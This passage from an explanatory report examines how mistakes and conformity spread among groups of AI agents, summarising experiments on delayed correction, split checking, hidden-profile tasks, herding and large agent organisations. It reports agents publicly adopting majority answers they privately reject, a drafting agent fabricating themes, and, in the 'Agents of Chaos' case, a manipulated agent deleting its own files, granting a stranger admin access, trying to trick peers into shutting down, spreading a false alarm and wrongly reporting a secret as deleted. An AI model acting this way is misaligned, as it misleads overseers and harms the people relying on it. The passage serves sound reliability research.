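where $x_t$ is the error in round $t$, $\delta$ is the delay in rounds and $\beta$ is the strength of the correction. The error fades only if $\beta$ is positive and stays below

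$$2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}.$$

That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two rounds and 0.285 for five.

Suppose an estimate has been 10% too high for several rounds and the delay is two rounds. With a strength of 0.3, the error goes from 10% to 7%, 4% and 1%, overshoots to 2.6% too low, and then fades. With a strength of 0.8, it goes to 2%, then 6% too low, 14% too low and 15.6% too low. A few rounds later the estimate is 21.5% too high, worse than at the start. The verifier is right about the direction of the error every time, but it is checking an estimate that is two rounds old.

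The model also gives a rule for placing correctors, agents that pull the others towards the truth. It adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far the agents' beliefs would wander under random disturbances. In a test network of three tightly connected groups of five agents, eight correctors placed this way reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for prioritising the agents with the most connections. The rule's first three choices seem to have been in three different groups, as expected, since a second corrector in the same group adds less. But a better score on this measure doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In a small network in the paper, the placement that scores better leaves a larger average error.

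Nobody has tested the placement rule with language models, and there is little evidence of oscillation in real groups. In one experiment, software calculated a delayed correction and told agents to follow it while they estimated eight numerical quantities. With a correction strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With no delay, this happened in 0% to 4% of runs. Because the software imposed the correction rule, the experiment mainly shows that agents pass such a correction on.

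In a more natural experiment, three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four agents that always gave wrong answers. A verifier commented on either the agents' latest answers or their answers from five rounds earlier. The share of correct answers was about the same in both cases, and the researchers could not tell whether the delay made the answers fluctuate more.

With the misread quote, the review agent can avoid the problem by stating the correct price instead of asking for a reduction. If it writes "The price is 48,000 euros, see page 2 of the PDF", the analysis agent can apply the correction twice without harm. Delay is a bigger risk for estimates that can't be checked against a document, such as how long the installation will take.

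### Splitting the documents between checkers

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that deliberately gives its checkers different documents. The Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares every factual claim in the draft with the sources and sends the draft back if any claim lacks support. The Critic, which cannot see the sources, then judges whether the text is clear, complete and well argued. It scores the draft out of 100, and the Composer revises until the score reaches the usual threshold of 85.

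The Critic doesn't see the sources, so it reads the argument as an ordinary reader would. A reviewer who knows the evidence may fill a gap in the argument without noticing. The Critic has no tool for listing source documents, so no instruction or mistake can make it open them. In the warehouse pipeline, the review agent worked like a Critic with no Corroborator before it.

The system ran 474 small writing projects, and 327 finished successfully. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 documents it checked (52%). Among the 98 projects with full scoring records, the average score rose 24.9 points between the first and last drafts, over an average of 4.3 rounds.

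It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real. The Critic awards the scores, and the system keeps revising until they pass 85, so the procedure itself produces part of the rise. No human experts checked the Corroborator's verdicts, and the study did not compare the system with a single agent or with a Critic that could see the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models. The system drafted the paper about itself, under human direction.

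A checker that tossed a coin would reject about half of all drafts, so the rejection rate near one half that Waites presents as a sign of genuine quality control doesn't establish it on its own. A rejection means only that the documents provided don't support a claim. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system itself, and some of the features they described existed but weren't documented. A Corroborator could also approve a false claim. If the company had filed the research agent's message as a source and left out the PDF, a Corroborator would find full support for 84,000 euros.

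One project shows both the value of the arrangement and its weak points. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of literature using only a search transcript with titles, authors and short extracts. It invented the themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. In the second, the Composer admitted the problem and asked for clarification, but the Corroborator rejected that as fabricated too, which looks like a false alarm. The third draft only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it 28 points. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and suggested four alternatives, and the draft scored 85. Waites describes the refusal as uninstructed, although the Composer's prompt forbids fabrication and a prompt shared by all the agents includes an instruction to admit uncertainty.

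### What checking costs

The gates in Singh and Pawar's pipeline used no language model and added only about 0.9 seconds to each run. This was possible because someone had already collected the right answers.

A Corroborator has to read the sources, which costs more. Completed projects in Waites's system cost an average of $0.29 in model fees. Dividing the full $149 bill, which includes projects that failed or that users abandoned, by the 327 successes gives about $0.46 each. Neither figure includes human supervisors' time.

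Whether a check is worth its price depends on the errors it removes and the false alarms it causes. Suppose a share $p$ of prices is wrong, a check catches a share $d$ of those, and an error that gets through costs $L$. The check itself costs $c$, it wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct prices, and dealing with each flag costs $h$. The average gain per price is then

$$pdL - c - h\,[pd + (1-p)f].$$

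If 5% of prices are wrong, the check catches 80% of them, and a missed error costs 2,000 euros, the check prevents an average loss of 80 euros per price. If the check costs 0.30 euros, 10% of correct prices raise false alarms, and each flag costs 10 euros to deal with, the net gain is about 78 euros per price. For taxi receipts, where a mistake might cost 20 euros, the same check costs 1.65 euros per receipt and prevents only 0.80 euros of losses. Most of that cost comes from people dealing with false alarms, so a slightly more expensive check that raises fewer of them could still be worthwhile.

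Gates on every message would also slow the work and use more tokens. In the *From Spark to Fire* experiments, the strictest setting used far more tokens than the least token-intensive one but produced only slightly more usable, clean results. An organisation with a limited budget could start by gating claims that would cause serious problems if wrong and that many other agents will reuse.

Singh and Pawar recommend checking information before any agent writes it to lasting memory, although they didn't test this. The misread quote is a strong case for their recommendation. If ten later budgets use the research agent's note of 3 March, checking the note against the PDF before the agent saves it protects all ten, while checking a finished report protects only that report.

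## Why several agents can agree on the same mistake

Singh and Pawar's three gates caught barely more errors than the first gate alone, because all three ran the same program. Agents that check each other can also miss the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

Suppose three agents check each price, and each agent misses 20% of the wrong ones. The number that get past all three depends on how far their misses overlap:

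| How the misses overlap | Wrong prices that pass all three | Chance that a price with three approvals is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Half of each checker's misses are errors nobody can see | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Identical | 20% | 1.0% |

In the middle row, 10 of every 100 errors are invisible to all three checkers. Each checker also misses 10 of the other 90, but on average only about 0.1 of those 90 get past all three (90 × (1/9)³). Adding seven more checkers of the same kind would still let 10 errors through. Replacing one of the three with a checker that also misses 20% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the others', would let through only about 2.2.

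The last column assumes that 5% of prices are wrong and that the checkers approve every correct price. A manager who sees three approvals can't tell which row applies, even though a wrong price is about 25 times as likely in the bottom row as in the top one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes how people trust agreement as evidence when they think the reviewers are independent.

### Three reports of 84,000 euros

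Suppose three research agents all report that the supplier quoted 84,000 euros. Each may have misread the poor scan separately, as in the earlier example of correlated errors. Or two may have misread it, while the third read 48,000 and changed its answer after seeing their messages. In both cases the channel log could contain three messages with the same wrong price.

If no agent ever had the right price, the company needs a different reader or a better scan. If an agent had the right price and gave it up, the company needs to keep agents from abandoning correct answers. Asking each agent for its answer before it sees anyone else's would show which case applies.

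### Agents that choose alike

Anthropic's study of August 2026 found several cases of agents converging on the same choice, including the 18 out of 30 that picked the same branch name. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

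Identical choices can cause trouble even if each would be harmless alone. In one experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and could coordinate only through it. They wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic's explanation is that two agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them. If these are the same, many agents will probably make the same bad decision. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. None of these examples involves a misread fact, so they are only indirect evidence that two agents would misread the same table.

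### Facts that only one agent has

Researchers often study the other cause with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists developed for human groups in the 1980s. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers, North and South. All four know that North is 6,000 euros cheaper and delivers two weeks sooner. One agent also knows that North's unit needs a new power supply for 9,000 euros. Another knows that North's warranty excludes weekends, a third knows that North's last delivery was a month late, and the fourth knows that South's price includes a year of maintenance. Each agent has good reason to prefer North, but the six facts together favour South. The group can find this out only if each agent shares the fact that it alone knows.

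Human groups are bad at pooling what their members know. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), they talk much more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member has. When the facts are split among members, groups also choose correctly less often than when every member has all the facts.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a task of this kind, with 400 episodes for each model and a vote after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Most models scored lower because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option and discussion rarely led the group to the right one. Two–two ties, which give neither option a majority, may also lower the scores somewhat.

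A single agent given all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed to pool their facts. The scores alone don't show whether the agents never mentioned their private facts or mentioned them and were ignored.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested 15 models on a similar set of tasks called HiddenBench. Groups were more accurate after discussion than before it, but they still did not reliably bring out the unshared facts, even when their members reasoned well alone.

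### When agents keep quiet

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked for the point at which discussion stops helping. In each round they recorded the answer each agent gave to the group, and separately asked it the same question after telling it that nobody would see its reply. When an agent whose earlier private answer differed from the majority's then gave the group the majority's answer, they counted this as withholding, or as internalisation if its private answer had changed too. They don't claim that a private answer shows what a model really believes.

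Their mathematical model starts with a group in which almost everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, an agent with the right answer withholds it with probability $c$. If it does, it adopts the wrong answer as its own with probability $a$. If it speaks up, other agents may reconsider, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly this reconsidering favours the right answer. The share of agents that are right is then multiplied each round by

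$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The correct minority grows only if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that the withholding rate has to stay below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, so the limit on withholding is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents withhold 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round and eventually disappears if they withhold 70% of the time.

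In the warehouse case, an agent that reconsiders the price without opening the PDF has nothing to move it towards 48,000. Its $\gamma$ and the limit are therefore both roughly zero. In this model, even a group whose members always said what they believed couldn't recover the price by talking.

The researchers then estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. They told some groups to answer honestly, told others to value cohesion, and gave the rest neither instruction. Withholding was lowest with the honesty instruction and highest with the cohesion instruction. The further a group's withholding rate was above its own limit, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical cases, but it was unclear on a set of multi-step questions, where reconsidering tended to make answers worse.

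To check that withholding was the cause, they also directly controlled whether agents withheld their views. Forcing agents to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the gain from discussion. Forcing them to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models in this test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but their private answers moved to the majority's side more often. They also tended to share facts that supported their own choice and hold back facts that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. The reasoning models also gained more when their reasoning was switched off. The agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so a group that can argue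 in ordinary prose might do better.

Some agents seem to work out the right answer and then state the wrong one. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, describes a test in which the prompt included a claim that named auditors had already agreed on a wrong answer. In one sequence of models, the score for how well the reasoning supported the right answer was 0.71, while the accuracy of the final answers was 0.21. Because the auditors' consensus was part of the prompt, no agent could have changed it by objecting. *Herd Behavior* (2025) links conformity to the gap between an agent's confidence in its own answer and its confidence in its peers.

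### The first thirty votes

A shared channel often shows how many agents have already approved something. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how such counts affect later judgements. They copied the design of Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

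The agents chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this with no information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of these groups also saw the list sorted by popularity.

The counts moved every model's agents away from the choices they made alone. By the paper's measure, the average model moved about nine times as far as people had in the original experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ordered by popularity. With the popularity ordering, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. Groups using the same model and the same songs also ended up with different favourites, depending on who chose first. When songs were ordered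 by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent agents' judgement did, for all 13 models. Human groups had tended to drift back towards the better-liked songs, but the agents did so less.

A song has no correct rating, so the experiment measures lost independence, not factual error. The comparison with humans is also rough, because people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. But the counts could affect both which songs an agent opened and how it judged them, and agents in a company also choose what to review and how to judge it. If a budget already has three approvals, a fourth reviewer may judge it more leniently or review another document instead.

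Hashemi and colleagues found that reasoning models and models with higher scores on general benchmarks followed the crowd less. Mansuri and colleagues found that turning on reasoning within one model reduced the gain from discussion. These results may not conflict, because Hashemi and colleagues compared different models, and something other than reasoning may have made some of them more independent. The agents in Hashemi and colleagues' study also saw only counts, with no arguments or evidence to share selectively.

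Agents may be more easily persuaded when more of their contacts accept a claim, even if the proportion stays the same. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but did so far more often when 20 of its 100 contacts had. An error could therefore look more credible on a company-wide channel than in a small group, even if the same proportion of readers had accepted it.

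### What changes with the size of the group

A company might test four agents, find no problem, and then run a hundred, but *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that group size can change the outcome. In its experiments, agents played a naming game. The software repeatedly picked two agents and asked each to choose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Nobody asked the whole group to agree, but almost every group ended up using one word.

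Groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" 59.9% of the time. The share rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of a hundred, and practically 100% for groups of a thousand. A few chance results early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but a large group has so many encounters that a slight tendency shared by the agents decides it instead.

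Groups sometimes leaned differently from their individual members. Agents with no initial preference could form groups with a strong one. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The researchers ran the large groups with stored probabilities extracted from the models, and checked these against direct runs. The game rewards agreement and has no right answer, so it doesn't measure how mistakes about prices spread. It is still a reason to test a system at the size the company will use, because results from a three-agent pilot may not carry over.

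Agents can also converge without any reward. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority. Llama 3 70B agents could keep a consensus in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups.

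That ability helps agents agree on a file format, but it is risky when they have to choose a price. A related study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), describes each agent's behaviour as a competition between conformity to the majority and the model's own leaning towards certain positions. A model has no leaning towards a price of 48,000 euros, so little would stop it from following the majority.

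### A mistaken belief about grading

In July 2026, a false belief spread among agents outside a designed experiment. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), drawing on published investigations, recounts that they came to expect a grader to judge their work by inspecting their transcripts. They passed this belief to one another and organised much of their effort around it. There was a grader, but it did not inspect the transcripts. Some agents adopted cryptographic signatures to check one another's identities, but these could not confirm that a sender was right about the grading. Agents with the same training and task might also have reached the belief separately, so it is hard to say how much of it the messages created and how much they reinforced.

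### Openness against independence

The shared channel is meant to let any agent object to a mistake, but an agent that reads the channel before forming its own view is no longer an independent check.

Suppose three agents read the quote, each has a 20% chance of reading 84,000, and the company accepts the majority's price. If they read it independently, the company gets the wrong price 10.4% of the time. If the second and third agents always copy the first, it gets the wrong price 20% of the time, the same as with one agent. If they copy the first agent half the time and otherwise read the quote themselves, it gets the wrong price 17.6% of the time. Copying half the time removes three quarters of the benefit of having three agents.

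Closing the channel isn't a solution either, because the four agents choosing between North and South would never learn each other's facts. A reasonable compromise is to keep agents apart while they form their first answers and let them talk afterwards. An agent that has already recorded 48,000 can then see that it disagrees with the others, which gives them a specific difference to discuss.

### Private first answers

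A message bus could enforce this by holding each agent's answer until all have arrived. The log would then show each agent's answer from before the discussion, which would help an investigator decide whether the agents had made the same mistake separately or had adopted it from one another.

Some evidence supports this approach. In the tests of false group memories, telling GPT-4o to settle on an answer before considering the group's claims more than halved its losses. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that unguided debate between copies of one model amplified errors and often did worse than a single isolated model on hard questions. Agents that corrected their own work in isolation did better, which suggests that some tasks need no discussion.

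Private answers protect against conformity but not against errors the agents share. If all three agents misread the scan in the same way, all three sealed answers will be 84,000, and the manager may trust them more because the procedure was careful.

### Different models and separate evidence

Using different models should help with shared blind spots. *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports 36 experiments on three benchmarks, with 12,804 trajectories (records of agents' steps). In groups dominated by related models, adding agents made wrong courses of action more stable and did not make the right answer more likely. Flint and colleagues' results on word choice are consistent with this. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". They didn't test mixed groups, so their work doesn't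 show whether the tendencies would cancel out or the strongest would win.

If the 4 and the 8 are smudged, two unrelated models reading the same scan may both read 84,000, so besides using different models, the company needs evidence from another source. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varied the share of documents that trading agents had in common and linked greater overlap to herding. One warehouse agent could read the PDF, another could ask the supplier for the total without mentioning a figure, and a third could compare the price with last year's order.

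Running a test can also provide separate evidence. The Times Higher Education article *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 research agents in which running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

Dividing the evidence turns an ordinary task into a hidden-profile task, in which the group must pool facts that only some members hold. Waites's system avoids some of this difficulty by letting the agent with the sources reject a draft, so the agents don't have to persuade each other. In a group that decides by vote, the agent with last year's order may never mention it. Agents should therefore post the facts they found along with their conclusions, so that others can combine them.

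### Protecting the agent that disagrees

Mansuri and colleagues found that their honesty instruction increased the gain from discussion, and it is the easiest remedy to apply. It does less for models that already speak openly but leave out evidence against their own answer. A company using such models could require each message to include the strongest fact against its conclusion. That seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test it.

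Telling agents to trust dissenters more would help in a hidden-profile task, where the lone dissenter has the decisive fact, but it would have made things worse among the scouts, where the lone dissenter was lying. Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting or more sceptical overall will fix one failure and worsen the other. Courts partly solve this problem by discounting witnesses who have something to gain while still protecting a lone witness.

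A gate could apply a similar rule to agents. An objection that cites a source would block approval until another agent had opened that source, while an objection without one would only go into the log. The majority could not outvote a sourced objection, and a mistaken or dishonest objector could delay the work only until another agent had looked at the source.

How an agent words its objection probably matters too. Agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where a single private clue rules out an option, and most on the medical cases, where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared description. The research agent that read 48,000 would have a stronger case if it posted "Page 2: unit 30,000, controls 18,000" instead of only a different total.

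## What happened when whole organisations of agents were run

Most experiments on groups of agents change one part at a time, such as a label, a summary or a gate. A few research teams have built whole organisations of named agents, with shared records, memory and some form of checking, and let them work for hours or weeks. The teams mostly measured how much work the agents finished. The evidence on whether mistakes spread comes largely from single episodes.

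### Agensh, with up to 1,024 programmers

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that has no orchestrator. Its agents rebuild existing programs from scratch for the ProgramBench benchmark. They can run the original program and read its documentation, but they can't read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests measure how closely the copy behaves like the original.

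Every agent gets the same prompt, apart from the number in its name, and repeats five steps until the time runs out:

1. Read the goal, the current code, the messages and other agents' findings.
2. Choose a piece of work and announce it on a shared board.
3. Write the code, and post useful findings along the way.
4. Run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the results.
5. Merge the code into the shared version and post a summary of the change.

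The shared code is in a Git repository, which stores every version and records who changed what. Agents see announcements in the chat server's team channel when they finish their current turn. Direct messages reach them mid-turn, so two agents about to edit the same file can coordinate quickly.

The board is an append-only log of short entries, most of them limited to 100 characters. Each entry has a type:

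| Type | What it records |
|---|---|
| OBSERVED | Behaviour that an agent noticed in the original program |
| FACT | Something an agent has confirmed |
| FAIL | An idea that turned out to be wrong |
| CLAIM | Work that an agent has started, so that others choose something else |
| PATCH_SUMMARY | A finished change, with the files, the idea and the evidence |

These types give a reader some provenance because they separate what an agent noticed from what it confirmed. But the prompt also tells agents not to work out a colleague's FACT again or retry anything marked FAIL. If the warehouse's research agent had posted "FACT: quote totals 84,000", this prompt would have told the other agents not to open the PDF.

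Agensh has some protection against false facts, because agents compare their code with the original program and a wrong belief about the original's behaviour would often produce a mismatch. A false FAIL is harder to discover, because when an agent wrongly records that an approach doesn't work, the others avoid it and don't run the test that would expose the mistake. Zhan, Song and colleagues don't report how many entries were false.

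The experiments measured the share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. All the runs used GPT-5.6 Sol and lasted six hours. The working time in the table follows from the launch schedule, which started one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that.

| Agents | Agent-hours available | Tests passed, average of the five hardest tasks | Tests passed, pandoc only |
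|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 48 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 188 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 700 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | 4,840 | – | 55.06% |

Across the five tasks, 128 agents had about 117 times as much working time as one agent and passed about 50% more tests. The largest group, of 1,024 agents, attempted only pandoc, a document converter. On that task, it had almost seven times as much working time as 128 agents, and its pass rate was 4.12 percentage points higher.

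A company with a deadline might accept that trade-off. But the result is weak evidence for the design, because the paper gives no token counts and has no run without the board, the messages or the reviews. Some of the gain probably came from more agents trying more things, and the results don't show how much.

The logs contain one good example of cross-verification. In a run with 32 agents, several had approved a change to their copy of the programming language PHP when another agent found a counterexample. The group withdrew its approval, the change's author fixed the problem, and the others reviewed it again before one of them merged it. The prompt told agents to check and merge their own work, so they had started reviewing each other's without being told to. The counterexample outweighed several approvals because any agent could run it. Zhan and colleagues at Microsoft don't say how often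 this happened, or how many faulty changes got through.

Larger groups organised their reviews more. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers who had worked on similar code and returned to them later, making modest use of names as a track record. Two agents working on pandoc agreed that the author would test a change and send its exact version code to a colleague, who would validate and merge it, and others copied the procedure. With 1,024 agents, some specialised in merging. An author could contact several of them and hand the work to the first suitable one that replied, which is quick but doesn't necessarily select the most careful agent.

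### The same budget for one agent

Agensh took the idea for its board from an earlier system, DeLM. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) compares DeLM with a single Claude Code agent on ProgramBench, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a 120-minute limit. On ctags, a program that indexes source code, the single agent passed 34.32% of the tests within the limit. Two DeLM agents reached that score after about 95 minutes, and four reached it after about 60.

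The groups finished sooner but used more agent time in total. Two agents took 95 minutes (190 minutes of agent time) and four took an hour (240 minutes) to match what one agent did in 120 minutes. The paper attributes the gain to the coordination layer, because each agent used the same model and software as the baseline. This rules out better agents as the explanation, but the gain could also have come from having more agents.

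*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on ProgramBench, alone and with parallel subagents. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as high as the group, except on three hard tasks with a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time. On those tasks, the group overtook the single agent late in the run unless the group's code broke.

Part of the group's late advantage seems to come from how it divides the code. On one task the single agent put nearly everything into one file, and the group finished clearly ahead. Where the single agent split its code into modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better. Subagents also start with a fresh context and can check work they didn't write, but a single agent can do some of this too. These subagents differ from Agensh's peer agents, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. Still, it makes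 it risky to assume the board produced the whole gain from 19.31% to 28.78%.

Agents that work in parallel can also do worse than one agent if each knows only part of the job. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents that had separate, sometimes contradictory, requirements for the same code. On the contradictory tasks, a single agent with all the requirements succeeded 98% of the time, while agents with one requirement each succeeded 38% of the time. Both setups had the correct tests. Letting one agent hand its work to the next closed much of the gap with about the same number of tokens.

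Even when extra agents produce a better answer, the group has to recognise it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran three independent agents in parallel on machine-learning tasks. Their best result improved, but they became worse at picking it out, so the result they submitted was about as good as before. The paper concludes that coordination matters less for strong modern models than earlier work suggested.

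### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic reports a much larger advantage for a group of agents, which found 266 software vulnerabilities, against 21 for agents working separately. It gave the 45 agents in the group the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. The agents working separately searched assigned parts of the code and had no way to coordinate. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

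The coordinated agents used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The coordinated agents found nearly thirteen times as many vulnerabilities in total, but about three times as many per million tokens (9.9 against 3.2).

Anthropic had also told the separate agents to look only in each project's core directories, while the coordinated agents could search wherever they expected to find something. Roughly half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside the core directories. Counting only the other half leaves about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that basis. Much of the difference could therefore come from the freedom to choose where to search, which agents can have without a forum.

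The forum may still have helped, as agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The coordinated agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found, despite having four times the tokens.

This experiment was a weak test of error propagation because no agent built on another's findings. The reviews and the arbiter were meant to stop false reports, but Anthropic doesn't state how many they rejected. The same arrangement with Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, so the choice of model may have mattered most, although the two runs may have used different numbers of tokens.

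### Swarms that built a game

Programming a game together makes agents depend on each other much more. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository to create a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that someone then merges into the shared version or leaves unmerged.

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that were merged and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's sharing score for a file is the fraction that others wrote, so an agent that wrote 90% of a file scores 0.1 for it. Its overall score is an average that gives more weight to files in which it wrote more of the code. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18.

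| Models | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively much |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them unmerged. The newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had higher merge rates, largely because their agents avoided each other rather than because they coordinated better. Avoidance prevents conflicts over the same lines, but it probably also means that fewer agents know a file well enough to notice a mistake in it.

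Anthropic also varied how the agents were organised. Some groups got a general instruction to form teams, some got fixed roles such as programmer or play tester, and some got a chief executive that assigned all the work. These prompts made little difference. Every group produced a bad game with a baffling interface, and none of the games ran at a speed people could play. The merge rate therefore doesn't show whether the merged code was good. Two agents can merge incompatible ideas about the game without a conflict if they write them in different files.

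### Six agents with email and a chat server

The organisations described so far worked for hours on tasks their designers chose. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, Discord access and persistent memory, and ran them for two weeks. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

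Each agent kept its memory in text files, with one file for long-term notes and a daily log that was meant to be append-only. The agents could edit all these files, including the ones that held their own instructions. An agent called Ash deleted people's names from its notes and daily logs under pressure from a researcher who objected to being named in a public post.

Stable identifiers prevented impersonation only some of the time. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash noticed that the account's user ID had stayed the same and refused the researcher's requests. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and Ash took the researcher for Chris. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into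 the agent's instructions, so that it can check the ID in any channel.

A different agent, Flux, mistook its own messages in the shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself, although they were correctly labelled with its user ID. It began to post its source code so that it could compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake correctly but didn't step in, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes.

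Two other cases show how bad information could travel:

- A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document stayed editable, and the researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without any request to do so. The case doesn't establish whether Jarvis obeyed the document.
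- In the same disguise as Chris, a researcher told Ash that an invented person was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes worried recipients were asking the researchers about it.

In both cases Ash accepted a source and never checked it again. A versioned constitution would have let Ash compare the text it had agreed to with the text it was reading.

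Checking between agents produced mixed results. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, claiming to be their owner and warning that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email. They then asked the Discord account whether it was genuine, and it said it was, but a thief would have given the same answer. The agents congratulated each other on the redundancy of their checks, although both had relied on the same piece of evidence.

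In another case Doug corrected Mira. The same researcher had asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When both posted summaries of their recent work, Doug pointed out that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira decided to refuse such requests from then on. The shared channel helped here because Doug had dealt with the same researcher independently.

Mistakes were also easy to correct when the agents could test a claim immediately. Doug taught Mira a command for downloading research papers, and Mira tried it on its own machine. The downloaded file was suspiciously small and turned out to be a human-verification page. Doug suggested other methods, and one worked.

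Some of the false information started with an agent's report on its own work. Ash, for example, announced that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. Agents would have little reason to check a task that another agent had marked as finished.

We can't estimate how often anything happens from these case studies, because the researchers were looking for failures and didn't record every failed attempt. Humans also started most of the agents' actions, and the two models ran on separate servers, so differences between the pairs of agents could come from the model, the server or the people who talked to them.

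### Fifteen days in a simulated town

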